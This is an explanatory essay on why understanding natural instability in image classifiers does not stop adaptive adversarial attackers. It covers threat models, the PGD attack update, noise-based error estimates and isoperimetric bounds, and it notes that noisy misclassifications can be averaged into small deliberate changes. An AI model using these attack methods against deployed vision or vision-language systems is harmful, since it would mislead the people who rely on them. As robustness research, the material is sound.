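# Why understanding natural instability in vision systems does not by itself stop adaptive attackers

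## Natural instability, adaptive attackers and the objection

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "water bottle" or "backpack", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and they can be unstable, meaning that a change a person would hardly notice sometimes switches the label. Ordinary causes such as sensor noise, file compression or a slight movement of the camera can produce the switch. An attacker can also produce it deliberately by studying the network and working out which pixels to alter. Researchers who test the security of these systems have reason to doubt that a good explanation of the ordinary failures would also protect a system against the deliberate ones.

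### From pixels to a label

A vision network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. Software usually rescales each one to lie between 0 and 1, so every possible picture of that size is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. The network computes a score for each available label from these numbers and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the pixels, but the label switches abruptly where the two highest scores cross. These crossing points make up the decision boundary. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average "loss" over many labelled photographs. The loss is a number that grows as the score of the correct label falls behind the others.

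A *benign discontinuity* is an abrupt change in a vision system's output after a small change to the image that nobody made in order to cause it. "Benign" refers only to where the image change came from, and the consequences may still be bad. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart with a phone that nobody touched in between. MobileNetV2, a small network, labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". They then pointed five phone models at the same screen in a dark room and ran the same network on all the photographs. Accuracy was similar across phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the images at least one phone's photograph got a correct label and another's a wrong one. When they saved the same raw photographs in four file formats, accuracy moved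 by little more than one percentage point, but 9.66% of the images switched between right and wrong.

In most of these unstable cases, the network's confidence was low, so a little noise could change its answer, but there are exceptions. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave a vision-language model (a network that takes a picture and a question and produces text) a photograph and asked whether it contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left changed the answer from "yes" to "no", and the answer's probability swung widely instead of staying near one half.

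Some jumps are right. If a series of pictures blends a dog slowly into a muffin, a good classifier has to change its label somewhere along the way. A jump is a defect when the label changes and the correct label does not. The difference matters for the definition of an *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker chooses to make the system answer wrongly, usually by a small change to an ordinary image. Write f(x) for the network's label for a picture x, c(x) for the correct label, and x′ for the altered picture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions in use:

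- prediction change: f(x′) differs from f(x);
- error region: f(x′) differs from c(x′), the correct label of the altered picture;
- corrupted instance: f(x′) differs from c(x), the correct label of the original.

The definitions nearly coincide when the network is accurate and the change is too small to alter the correct label. They differ at a true border between categories, where a correct switch in the network's prediction counts as an adversarial example under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions but not under the error region definition.

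Sometimes there is no fact about where a classifier should switch from one label to another. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* calls two inputs Doppelgängers when a person cannot tell them apart. It calls a classification problem well defined if some classifier uses all the labels and never gives different labels to Doppelgängers. A row of grey patches can run from dark to light with each patch indistinguishable from the next. Any classifier that labels one end "dark" and the other "light" must then give different labels to some neighbouring pair, and no training will prevent it. If every array of pixels counts as an input, any picture can likewise be blended into any other in steps too small to notice. Categories such as "cat" and "dog" can then be well defined only over a narrower set of inputs, such as photographs of real scenes.

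### Why some jump is unavoidable

Kamberov's chain is the finite version of a short theorem in topology. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two separate open pieces. The cube of pixel values is connected because a straight line inside it joins any two pictures. A set of labels is discrete, meaning that no label is a limit of the others.

1. Let f be a continuous map from a connected space X to a discrete set of labels, and let y be a label that f gives to at least one picture.
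2. In a discrete set the single label y is both open and closed, so by continuity the pictures with label y form a set that is both open and closed in X.
3. In a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed; this set is not empty, so it is all of X, and f is constant.

A classifier that uses two labels is not constant, so it is not continuous, and the cube contains pictures with different labels that are arbitrarily close together. Such a pair is easy to find by repeatedly halving the line between a picture labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog". Each round labels an equal blend of the two end pictures and keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels. After twenty rounds, the end pictures still have different labels but differ by only about a millionth of the original difference.

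*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) bases much of its analysis on this result. The main text attributes the result to compactness, but the proof needs connectedness, which the appendix uses. Compactness is not enough because two separate closed intervals form a compact space, and a map that sends one to "cat" and the other to "dog" is continuous. The set of stored pictures is not connected either, since each pixel has only finitely many possible values, but the chain argument still applies. If you turn the cat into the dog by changing one pixel value by one step at a time, some single step switches the label.

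The theorem does not locate the jump. A classifier whose boundary ran only through coloured static would satisfy the theorem and never fail near a photograph. So the proof rules out perfect stability over the whole cube, but not stability near the pictures people take.

### Turnbull and Čevora's three sources

Turnbull and Čevora trace instability to the symmetries of images, the use of categories, and the gap between an image and the object it depicts.

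Symmetry means that a cat remains a cat when the picture is shifted, flipped or turned. Turnbull and Čevora count on the order of (mn)² such transformations for a picture of m by n pixels. Each transformed copy is a different point in the cube, often far from the original in pixel terms, and each needs its own surrounding region labelled "cat". A picture with another label is at least as close to the nearest copy as it is to the original, so more copies create more places where the boundary can come near it.

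They then argue that the problem shrinks at high resolution. As the number of dimensions k grows, the volume of a ball of fixed radius shrinks towards zero much faster than the number of copies grows, which is only as k². A randomly picked point is therefore less likely to fall close to a given boundary point or one of its copies, so they propose higher resolution as their first remedy. But the boundary has infinitely many points, so the total volume near it can be large even when the volume near each point is small. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a counterexample in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Spread the data evenly on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and label each point by its hemisphere, so that the equator is the boundary. The squares of the n coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/n, and Markov's inequality then shows that a point's distance from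 the plane of the equator exceeds 1/n^(1/4) with probability at most 1/√n. This bound on the distance shrinks as n grows, and for n = 150,528, at most one point in 388 lies more than about 0.05 from the plane.

Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, so the counterexample does not settle what happens to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same photographs to several resolutions and estimated the volume that each class of image takes up. The volumes shrank at least exponentially with dimension, which violates the assumptions behind several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. The networks still became more vulnerable as resolution rose. One test used photographs of vegetable seeds and a standard network (ResNet-50) with a denoising step in front. The mean squared pixel change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly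 fell from 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.76 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The trend held across their networks and defences, so raising the resolution looks counterproductive as a practical remedy, though they leave open whether geometry or network design is the cause.

One of Turnbull and Čevora's illustrations also deserves less weight than they give it. They colour each point of a square by which of four fixed vectors is nearest, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and the plot shows a region where the colours mix at the finest scale. All four vectors have coordinates that sum to 1, so for any point above and to the right of all of them, the distance to each is the sum of the point's own coordinates minus 1. The vectors tie, and the computer's rounding errors determine the colour. The mixed colours are therefore no evidence that simple filters create dense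 instability.

The categorical source of instability combines the connectedness theorem with the way datasets are labelled. Training sets often give a picture one label even when it contains both a cat and a dog. Two networks can then disagree without either being wrong, and one network can switch between two correct answers. Turnbull and Čevora recommend labelling everything in the picture, which would remove this kind of false jump but not the topological one.

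The remaining source of instability is that a photograph loses information about an object's size, depth and surroundings. Infinitely many scenes could have produced the same photograph, including someone holding up a print of it. Two different objects can yield almost the same pixels, and no function of the pixels alone will separate them. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) reports that the vision-language model LLaVA described a dresser as a book when shown it from an accidental viewpoint, one that happens to hide an object's shape. More context, such as a second view, can supply missing information, which a better decision boundary cannot do.

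### What an attacker may do, and how

Turnbull and Čevora explain why unstable points exist. A security evaluation assumes someone is looking for them, and it needs rules about what that person may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these rules the *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the network and its defence, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything except a replaceable key is public.

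The attacker's *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change allowed to an image under a stated measure. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this measure, ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to eight levels on the usual 256-level scale. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

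The standard way of searching the budget is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail. With L for the loss, θ for the network's parameters and y for the correct label, each step is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ).

The attacker begins at the original picture or at a random point within the budget. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and the attacker can compute it efficiently with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit, and in practice the attacker also keeps each value between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255,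 a value that starts at the original and keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. The attacker repeats the step until the label is wrong or the loss stops rising, and often restarts from other random points.

Bastounis and colleagues explain the use of the gradient's sign with the simplest classifier, one that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and compares it with a threshold. If no value may move by more than ε, the largest change in the sum comes from moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and with 150,528 values that total can be large even when ε is tiny. Close to any given picture, a network usually behaves almost like a weighted sum. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step because this approximation becomes less accurate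 as the picture changes.

PGD searches for adversarial examples and can miss some that exist. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test pictures correctly and PGD finds a successful change for 35 of those. The accuracy under attack is 60%. Robust accuracy cannot be higher, because those 35 changes are known to work. It can be lower, since some of the other 60 pictures may have adversarial examples that this run did not find, perhaps because the step was too large or the gradient misleading. If a better attack succeeds on 20 more, the figure drops to 40%. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

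The value of a test therefore depends on how well it searches for attacks. A *static attack* is chosen without regard to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt again. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as of very limited use, because researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, and these attacks may fail against a new design for incidental reasons. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues add that nobody can automate this adaptation because each defence needs its own analysis.

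### The objection

With these terms the objection takes the form of a short argument.

1. A study of natural instability measures how often a system fails when the changes come from some distribution, such as camera noise or small shifts, that does not depend on the particular network.
2. An adaptive attacker chooses the change after examining the network, and needs only one that works.
3. A failure can be rare under the distribution and still be present within the budget around almost every picture, and easy to find for someone who follows the gradient.
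4. So knowing the natural failure rate, explaining it, or lowering it does not by itself stop an adaptive attacker.

The premise about the distribution mostly describes method. Cidon and colleagues cut instability across phones by up to about 75% by retraining their network on noisy pictures, which helps anyone who ships an app to many kinds of phone. But the improvement is in an average over phones, and the differences between phones are not chosen to exploit the network's weak points, as an adaptive attacker's changes would be.

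*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of change can matter, even without gradients. The study applied small changes to thousands of pictures and recorded when a Qwen3 vision-language model's answer switched. Sideways shifts switched the answer in 6.2% of trials, but at least one shift switched it for 16.8% of the pictures. Over all the changes, the figures were 7.9% of trials and 37.6% of pictures, though some of the changes were written instructions laid over the image, which are not clearly benign. An attacker who can try every variant and keep whichever one works succeeds at the higher, per-picture rate, even with only a short list of changes prepared in advance, whereas PGD searches the whole perturbation budget.

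The argument depends mostly on the claim that rare failures can be easy to find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so testers would call the system flawless. An attacker with the gradient does not pick inputs at random, so the one-in-a-billion rate does not measure how much work the attack takes. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reports this pattern in ordinary image networks, where even large random noise failed to trigger the instability that a chosen change exposes. The argument requires a way to find failures as well as proof that they exist. Several of the theorems in the survey by Bastounis and colleagues prove that small harmful changes exist but give no method for computing them. For ordinary networks the gradient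 provides that method, and a defender who rejects the claim has to explain why the gradient and every substitute for it will fail.

Turnbull and Čevora concede the main point. They hope that a randomly picked input will seldom be unstable, which is the probability in the first premise. They add that the mere presence of adversarial examples is not a problem: "It is the ability of hostile actors to find them that causes practical issues." They propose limiting outsiders' access and queries, which does not depend on the analysis of symmetries, categories and depiction.

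The objection would fail against an insight that bounded the network's loss on every input within the attacker's budget. Mądry and colleagues define robust training as lowering the average of the worst loss that any permitted change to a picture can produce, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered pictures. If the worst loss for a picture is small, no permitted change to it fools the network, however much the attacker knows. In practice, training uses PGD to search for the worst change, so the guarantee depends on how well PGD finds it.

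Some knowledge of a network does give a true bound on how far a picture can move before its label changes. Suppose that moving the picture a straight-line distance d in the cube can change any score by at most Λ·d, and that the winning score leads the next by M. The leader can fall by Λ·d while a rival rises by Λ·d, so the label is safe as long as d is below M/(2Λ). Bastounis and colleagues show how to get a value for Λ by multiplying together the maximum stretch of each layer. For ten layers that can each double a distance, Λ is 1,024, and a lead of 5 protects the picture out to a distance of 0.0024. This is less than the 0.0039 that the picture moves when one colour value of one pixel changes by a single level. If no layer stretches distances, the same lead protects the picture out to 2.5, or about 1.6 levels on every value at once. Bastounis and colleagues warn that holding the layers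 to such a limit must, in some settings, reduce accuracy.

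## Random noise: what an error rate says about nearby attacks

Random noise reveals more about attacks than any other natural disturbance. If the decision boundary near a picture is flat, the share of noisy copies that a network gets wrong determines the exact distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation to argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. If they are right, studying natural instability is also a way to study security.

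### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a network correctly labels a picture x₀ with n pixel values, and we add to each value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let the error set E be all the pictures the network gets wrong, and assume that the noise never changes the correct label. Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x₀ lands in E, and let d be the straight-line distance from x₀ to the nearest point of E. If the boundary of E is flat, E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane.

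1. Let w be the arrow of length 1 that points from x₀ straight at the plane. A noisy copy has the form x₀ + σz, where z holds n independent draws from the standard bell curve. It is an error when it has moved at least d in the direction of w, which means σ(w·z) ≥ d.
2. The product w·z is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. Such a sum is itself a draw from the standard bell curve, whatever n is.
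3. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard draw falls below t. By symmetry, μ = Φ(−d/σ).
4. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into the matching t. For μ below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative and d is positive.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The formula for this distance does not include the number of pixel values, n, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n. With three values that length is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so a typical noisy copy is at distance 5.54, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. On the 256-level scale, this noise typically moves each value by about 25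 levels, while an attacker needs to move each by only about one if w spreads evenly over the values.

The gap arises because only movement along w brings an image closer to the boundary, and a random step in thousands of dimensions is almost entirely perpendicular to w. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that a change in a random direction must be on the order of √n times as long as the shortest successful one. They also showed that an attacker who can search freely within m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest. If m is 1% of n, the factor is only ten, however large the image. For curved boundaries, their proof requires the curvature to be very slight. For pure noise on CIFAR-10, a ball of radius at least 15,000 times d must fit against the boundary on either side. Franceschi (2018),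 in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the √n relation to other kinds of noise. The same analysis predicts that classifiers should easily tolerate quantization, the rounding of pixel values, which agrees with earlier experiments.

### What a perfect score in noise can rule out

Usually the network passes the test, and the tester must work out how much safety that implies. Suppose a million noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1 all get the right label. If the true error rate were μ, this would happen with probability (1 − μ)^1,000,000, which drops to 5% at μ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3 in a million. Φ⁻¹ of that rate is −4.53, so even for a flat boundary, the tester can conclude only that the nearest error is at least about 0.45 away. This is only about twice the distance for a 1% error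 rate.

Safety out to a distance of 1 would require an error rate of Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Confirming that rate for one photograph would take about 4 × 10²³ samples without an error, or more than twelve million years at a billion samples a second. Attackers are often allowed to go further than 1, since the common budget of 8/255 per pixel value lets them move a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 1.74.

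A tester can check for more distant boundaries by using more noise. At σ = 0.25, a flat boundary at distance 1 corresponds to an error rate of 3 in 100,000, which a tester can check with a million samples. (Randomized smoothing, a defence that labels a picture by a vote over many noisy copies, uses the same relation between error rate and distance.) But ordinary classifiers do badly in such noise. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.25 was right on only 62.2% of test pictures with that much noise. Even at σ = 0.1, a network trained for that noise level had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 on about 40% of test pictures. For those pictures, a flat boundary would be no more than 0.31 away.

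All these distances assume a flat boundary. Without that assumption, a perfect score on noisy copies rules out almost no nearby errors. For example, the error set could be a ball of radius 0.2 whose edge is 0.01 from the clean picture. Noisy copies at σ = 0.1 lie about 5.54 from the clean picture in all directions, so almost none would land in the ball, but an attacker would need a change of only 0.01.

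### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the relation on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some networks had ordinary training and some were trained on noisy pictures. One CIFAR-10 network was trained with *adversarial training*, the PGD-based robust training of Mądry and colleagues. For each test picture, the researchers found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1.

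Most results lay close to the line d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network was the furthest from it, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would predict. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how the networks behave in noise, and that explaining them does not require a strange decision boundary. The fit describes typical images, since each plotted point is a median over 50 images. PGD can also miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance.

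In one ImageNet example, a model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Estimating the safe distance from the poodle errors alone would have overstated it about tenfold.

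The close link between noise and attacks also helps the attacker. In one experiment on a CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy copies that the network got wrong at σ = 0.05, where a typical copy is 2.8 away from the original. Averaging largely cancelled the noise except for the part pointing towards the boundary. The network still got the averaged picture wrong, although it was only 0.33 from the original. PGD, with full access to the gradient, found an error at 0.12. So someone who can only submit noisy pictures and record the mistakes can use those mistakes to construct a much smaller deliberate change.

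MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was an exception. Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had released. It resists small changes to each pixel value, yet in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. In pepper noise, which adds scattered dark dots, it scored 27.5% against 81.4%. Earlier work had found that a digit classifier can resist small changes by thresholding its input, which in effect turns each pixel fully black or fully white and removes any change too small to cross the threshold. The resulting boundary is far from flat, and resistance to one kind of small change no longer goes with resistance to noise.

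### Common corruptions and the case for testing them

Noise is one of many natural disturbances. *Corruption robustness* is accuracy on pictures altered by random or natural processes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the usual benchmarks for it in 2018. The benchmarks use 15 corruptions, including blur, fog and loss of contrast, at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues obtained the following accuracies on the CIFAR-10 version, averaged over the five levels.

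| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 77.2% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 77.0% |
| On noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| On noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training and mild noise training both raise average accuracy, but at the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% for the ordinary network to 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with mild noise training. Training can thus make a network more stable under one natural disturbance and less stable under another.

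File compression caused a more abrupt failure. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures and tested it on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the public version of the benchmark, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files. People can hardly tell the two versions apart, but the network labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. Training had made the network fairly accurate on one kind of noise, but it lost most of that accuracy when the noise changed slightly, even with no attacker involved.

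Training a network on noisy pictures does not guarantee accuracy on new pictures with the same noise. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 99.9% of noisy copies of its training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy copies of new ones. An ordinary network correctly classifies about 95% of clean new pictures. By the half-space relation, errors in noise imply errors close to the clean picture, so a defender who wants to use noise training against attackers first has to close the gap in accuracy between training pictures and new ones.

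Ford and colleagues give good evidence that natural tests can be informative about attacks. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, learned denoising, and random resizing and padding, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made the gradient useless to standard attacks. If the designers had run the noise test, they would have had reason to doubt their defences before anyone built a new attack. The test also takes little computation because it needs no gradient and no search. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for each picture, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

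The reply establishes that noise can expose a false defence, but not that a good score in noise indicates a real one. In the table, the network trained on mild noise beats the adversarially trained one by nine points in shot noise, yet Ford and colleagues found adversarial training better against small deliberate changes, so ranking the two by noise would put them in the wrong order. A designer who expects the noise test can also train for it. The MNIST classifier would fail the test despite its real resistance to small changes. The test is best used as a warning. If a supposed defence does not improve accuracy in noise, that needs an explanation, such as the thresholding in the MNIST case, before anyone believes the defence works.

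Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers report corruption results next to attack results, and some now do. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares networks on seven datasets by clean accuracy, the average over five corruptions, and the average under attacks, including ten-step PGD. It averages the attack results over four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. This average is convenient for ranking networks, but it does not give robust accuracy at any single budget and can hide a sharp drop in accuracy at the largest.

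Another line of work tries to make the noise test more cautious. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) observes that existing measures of the probability of failure assume a fixed noise distribution, which testers rarely know. It instead learns the distribution, within an allowed set, that gives the lowest estimate of robustness. This is closer to the attacker's point of view, but it still measures the probability of failure under random changes and does not bound what one chosen change can do.

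### When large noise finds nothing

The half-space relation implies that random noise reveals nearby errors only if it is long enough. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues examine noise that is too short. They trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. For each correctly labelled picture, they computed the gradient once and stepped in that direction until the label changed, up to a distance of 5. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to two, five or ten times the length of the successful attack.

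The attack worked on 90% of test pictures in the median class pair. At least one of the 2,000 random changes worked on 0.17% of those pictures when the noise was up to twice as long as the attack, on 2.6% at up to five times and on 41% at up to ten times. Random noise revealed the weakness less often on large pictures. The attack succeeded on 94% of pictures for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, but noise up to ten times as long as the attack worked on only 2.5% of those.

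A theorem in the same work explains the pattern. If a flat boundary lies at distance d and the noise is uniform over a ball of radius r, a random change crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when r is five times d, and one in ten million when r is ten times d. At 24 times d, the ratio in Ford and colleagues' example, the limit is 3.5%, so their 1% error rate falls within it. The two studies therefore describe the same geometry with noise of different lengths. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise would have to be about 167 times as long as the shortest attack to cause errors 1% of the time.

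The measured rates are well above the theorem's limit. At ten times the attack's length, 2,000 samples should find an error for at most about one picture in 5,000, but they found one for 41%. The boundary could be curved, or the attack could be stepping further than necessary because it follows a single gradient. If the true distance were half the measured one, the limit would rise to about 1% per sample, and 2,000 samples would have a good chance of finding an error.

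Sutton and colleagues also give a reason why better classifiers can be harder to test. In one of their models, two classes fill half-balls whose flat faces point toward each other. If the faces touch, the error rate under random changes stays above zero in any number of dimensions. If a gap separates them, the rate falls exponentially with dimension, but most points remain vulnerable to a deliberate change slightly larger than their distance from the boundary. The gap is desirable because it keeps pictures away from the boundary and makes ordinary errors rare, but it also removes the errors that would have warned a tester.

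Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improves resistance to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced the share of pictures open to attack, and that heavy noise greatly reduced accuracy. With Sutton and colleagues' mildest noise, successful attacks on test pictures became shorter on average for all nine class pairs they report. This doesn't necessarily mean the boundary moved closer, because training on noise may have made the gradient a better guide for a one-step attack. Neither study found that training on noise comes close to removing adversarial examples.

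### What isoperimetric inequalities prove

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every network, whatever the shape of its boundary. An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest boundary that a region of a given size can have. In the plane, for example, the shortest curve enclosing a given area is a circle. The Gaussian version measures a region by the probability that a noisy image falls inside it, instead of by area. Among all error sets with probability μ, half-spaces gain the least probability when every point within a distance t is added. Any error set expanded this way therefore has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

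This reaches one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. So if 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated this median distance by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. It was close to the theoretical maximum for all five networks they examined. A redesign therefore can't move errors much farther from noisy pictures without also lowering the error rate in noise.

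The inequality applies to noisy pictures, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. Suppose the errors are all the pictures more than 5.7 away from a clean CIFAR-10 picture. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are then errors, and half of the copies are within 0.2 of an error, but the clean picture is 5.7 away from the nearest one. Ford and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only noisy pictures, and their statement about clean pictures depends on their measurements.

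Similar results exist for other random inputs. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) applies an isoperimetric inequality to strings of n random bits. According to the summary in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), an attacker who may flip on the order of √n bits can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that takes fewer than 120 flips. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such theories, which start from errors the classifier already makes, from theorems that derive adversarial examples from the geometry of the problem and apply even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors.

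Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a theorem of the geometric kind for the cube of pixel values. Take any classifier and any class whose label covers at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class's pictures, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the cube. Then a random picture from the class is either misclassified or within a straight-line distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

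1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1 this is 99.97%, regardless of the number of pixels. Real photographs are much more concentrated. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture used only half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, more than three times the length of heavy visible noise. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of natural images and call the question in their title "ill-posed". They also list ways around the theorem, such as letting the classifier decline to answer or making adversarial examples too hard to compute.

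Shafahi and colleagues' work also weakens the idea that high dimension itself causes vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the length of the picture. The enlarged digits are therefore no harder to protect. Ordinary training still produced more vulnerable networks at larger sizes, while adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling, so for these digits, at least, the vulnerability at high resolution came from the training. CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of values, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the photographs.

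*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) avoids assumptions about density by counting all possible pictures. In any classifier of n × n pictures, at most one class can contain more than half of them. In every other class, changing on the order of n of the n² pixels is enough to relabel most pictures. For 224 × 224 pictures, the paper's formula implies that changing 367 of the 50,176 pixels is enough for 99% of such a class. No general bound can be much tighter, because a classifier that only checks whether a picture's total brightness is above the midpoint matches this one up to a constant factor.

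Nearly all possible pictures are static, and the theorem allows each pixel it alters to change completely. The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels pictures on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. Changing a few hundred pixels can draw the outline of a parachute on static, and the person would then be right to label it. So the theorem does not distinguish a network's mistake from a correct change of label, and it does not show that a given photograph has a nearby adversarial example.

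The survey by Bastounis and colleagues tabulates the assumptions behind twelve lines of theoretical work on vulnerability to attack. Only three cover an arbitrary input, and each of those requires a linear classifier, a network approximated as linear, or a network with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) adds another result for random weights. None of the twelve covers an arbitrary photograph and an ordinary trained network without simplifying the network. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice, but they consider the theory good enough to advise testers that random attacks alone are not a sufficient stress test.

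## One-pixel shifts: removing a natural instability can cost robustness

Nobody knows how to make a network fully accurate in noise, so the noise studies cannot show what happens to attacks once a natural instability is gone. Researchers can test this with small shifts, because they know why moving a picture by one pixel can change its label and can build networks in which it never does. If removing a natural instability gave security, these networks would be harder to attack.

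### Why one pixel matters

Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over the picture and produce a map of how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the map moves with it. Many networks end by averaging each final map over all positions, which discards the pattern's location. A network with only these parts would give a shifted picture the same scores as the original, apart from effects at the edges.

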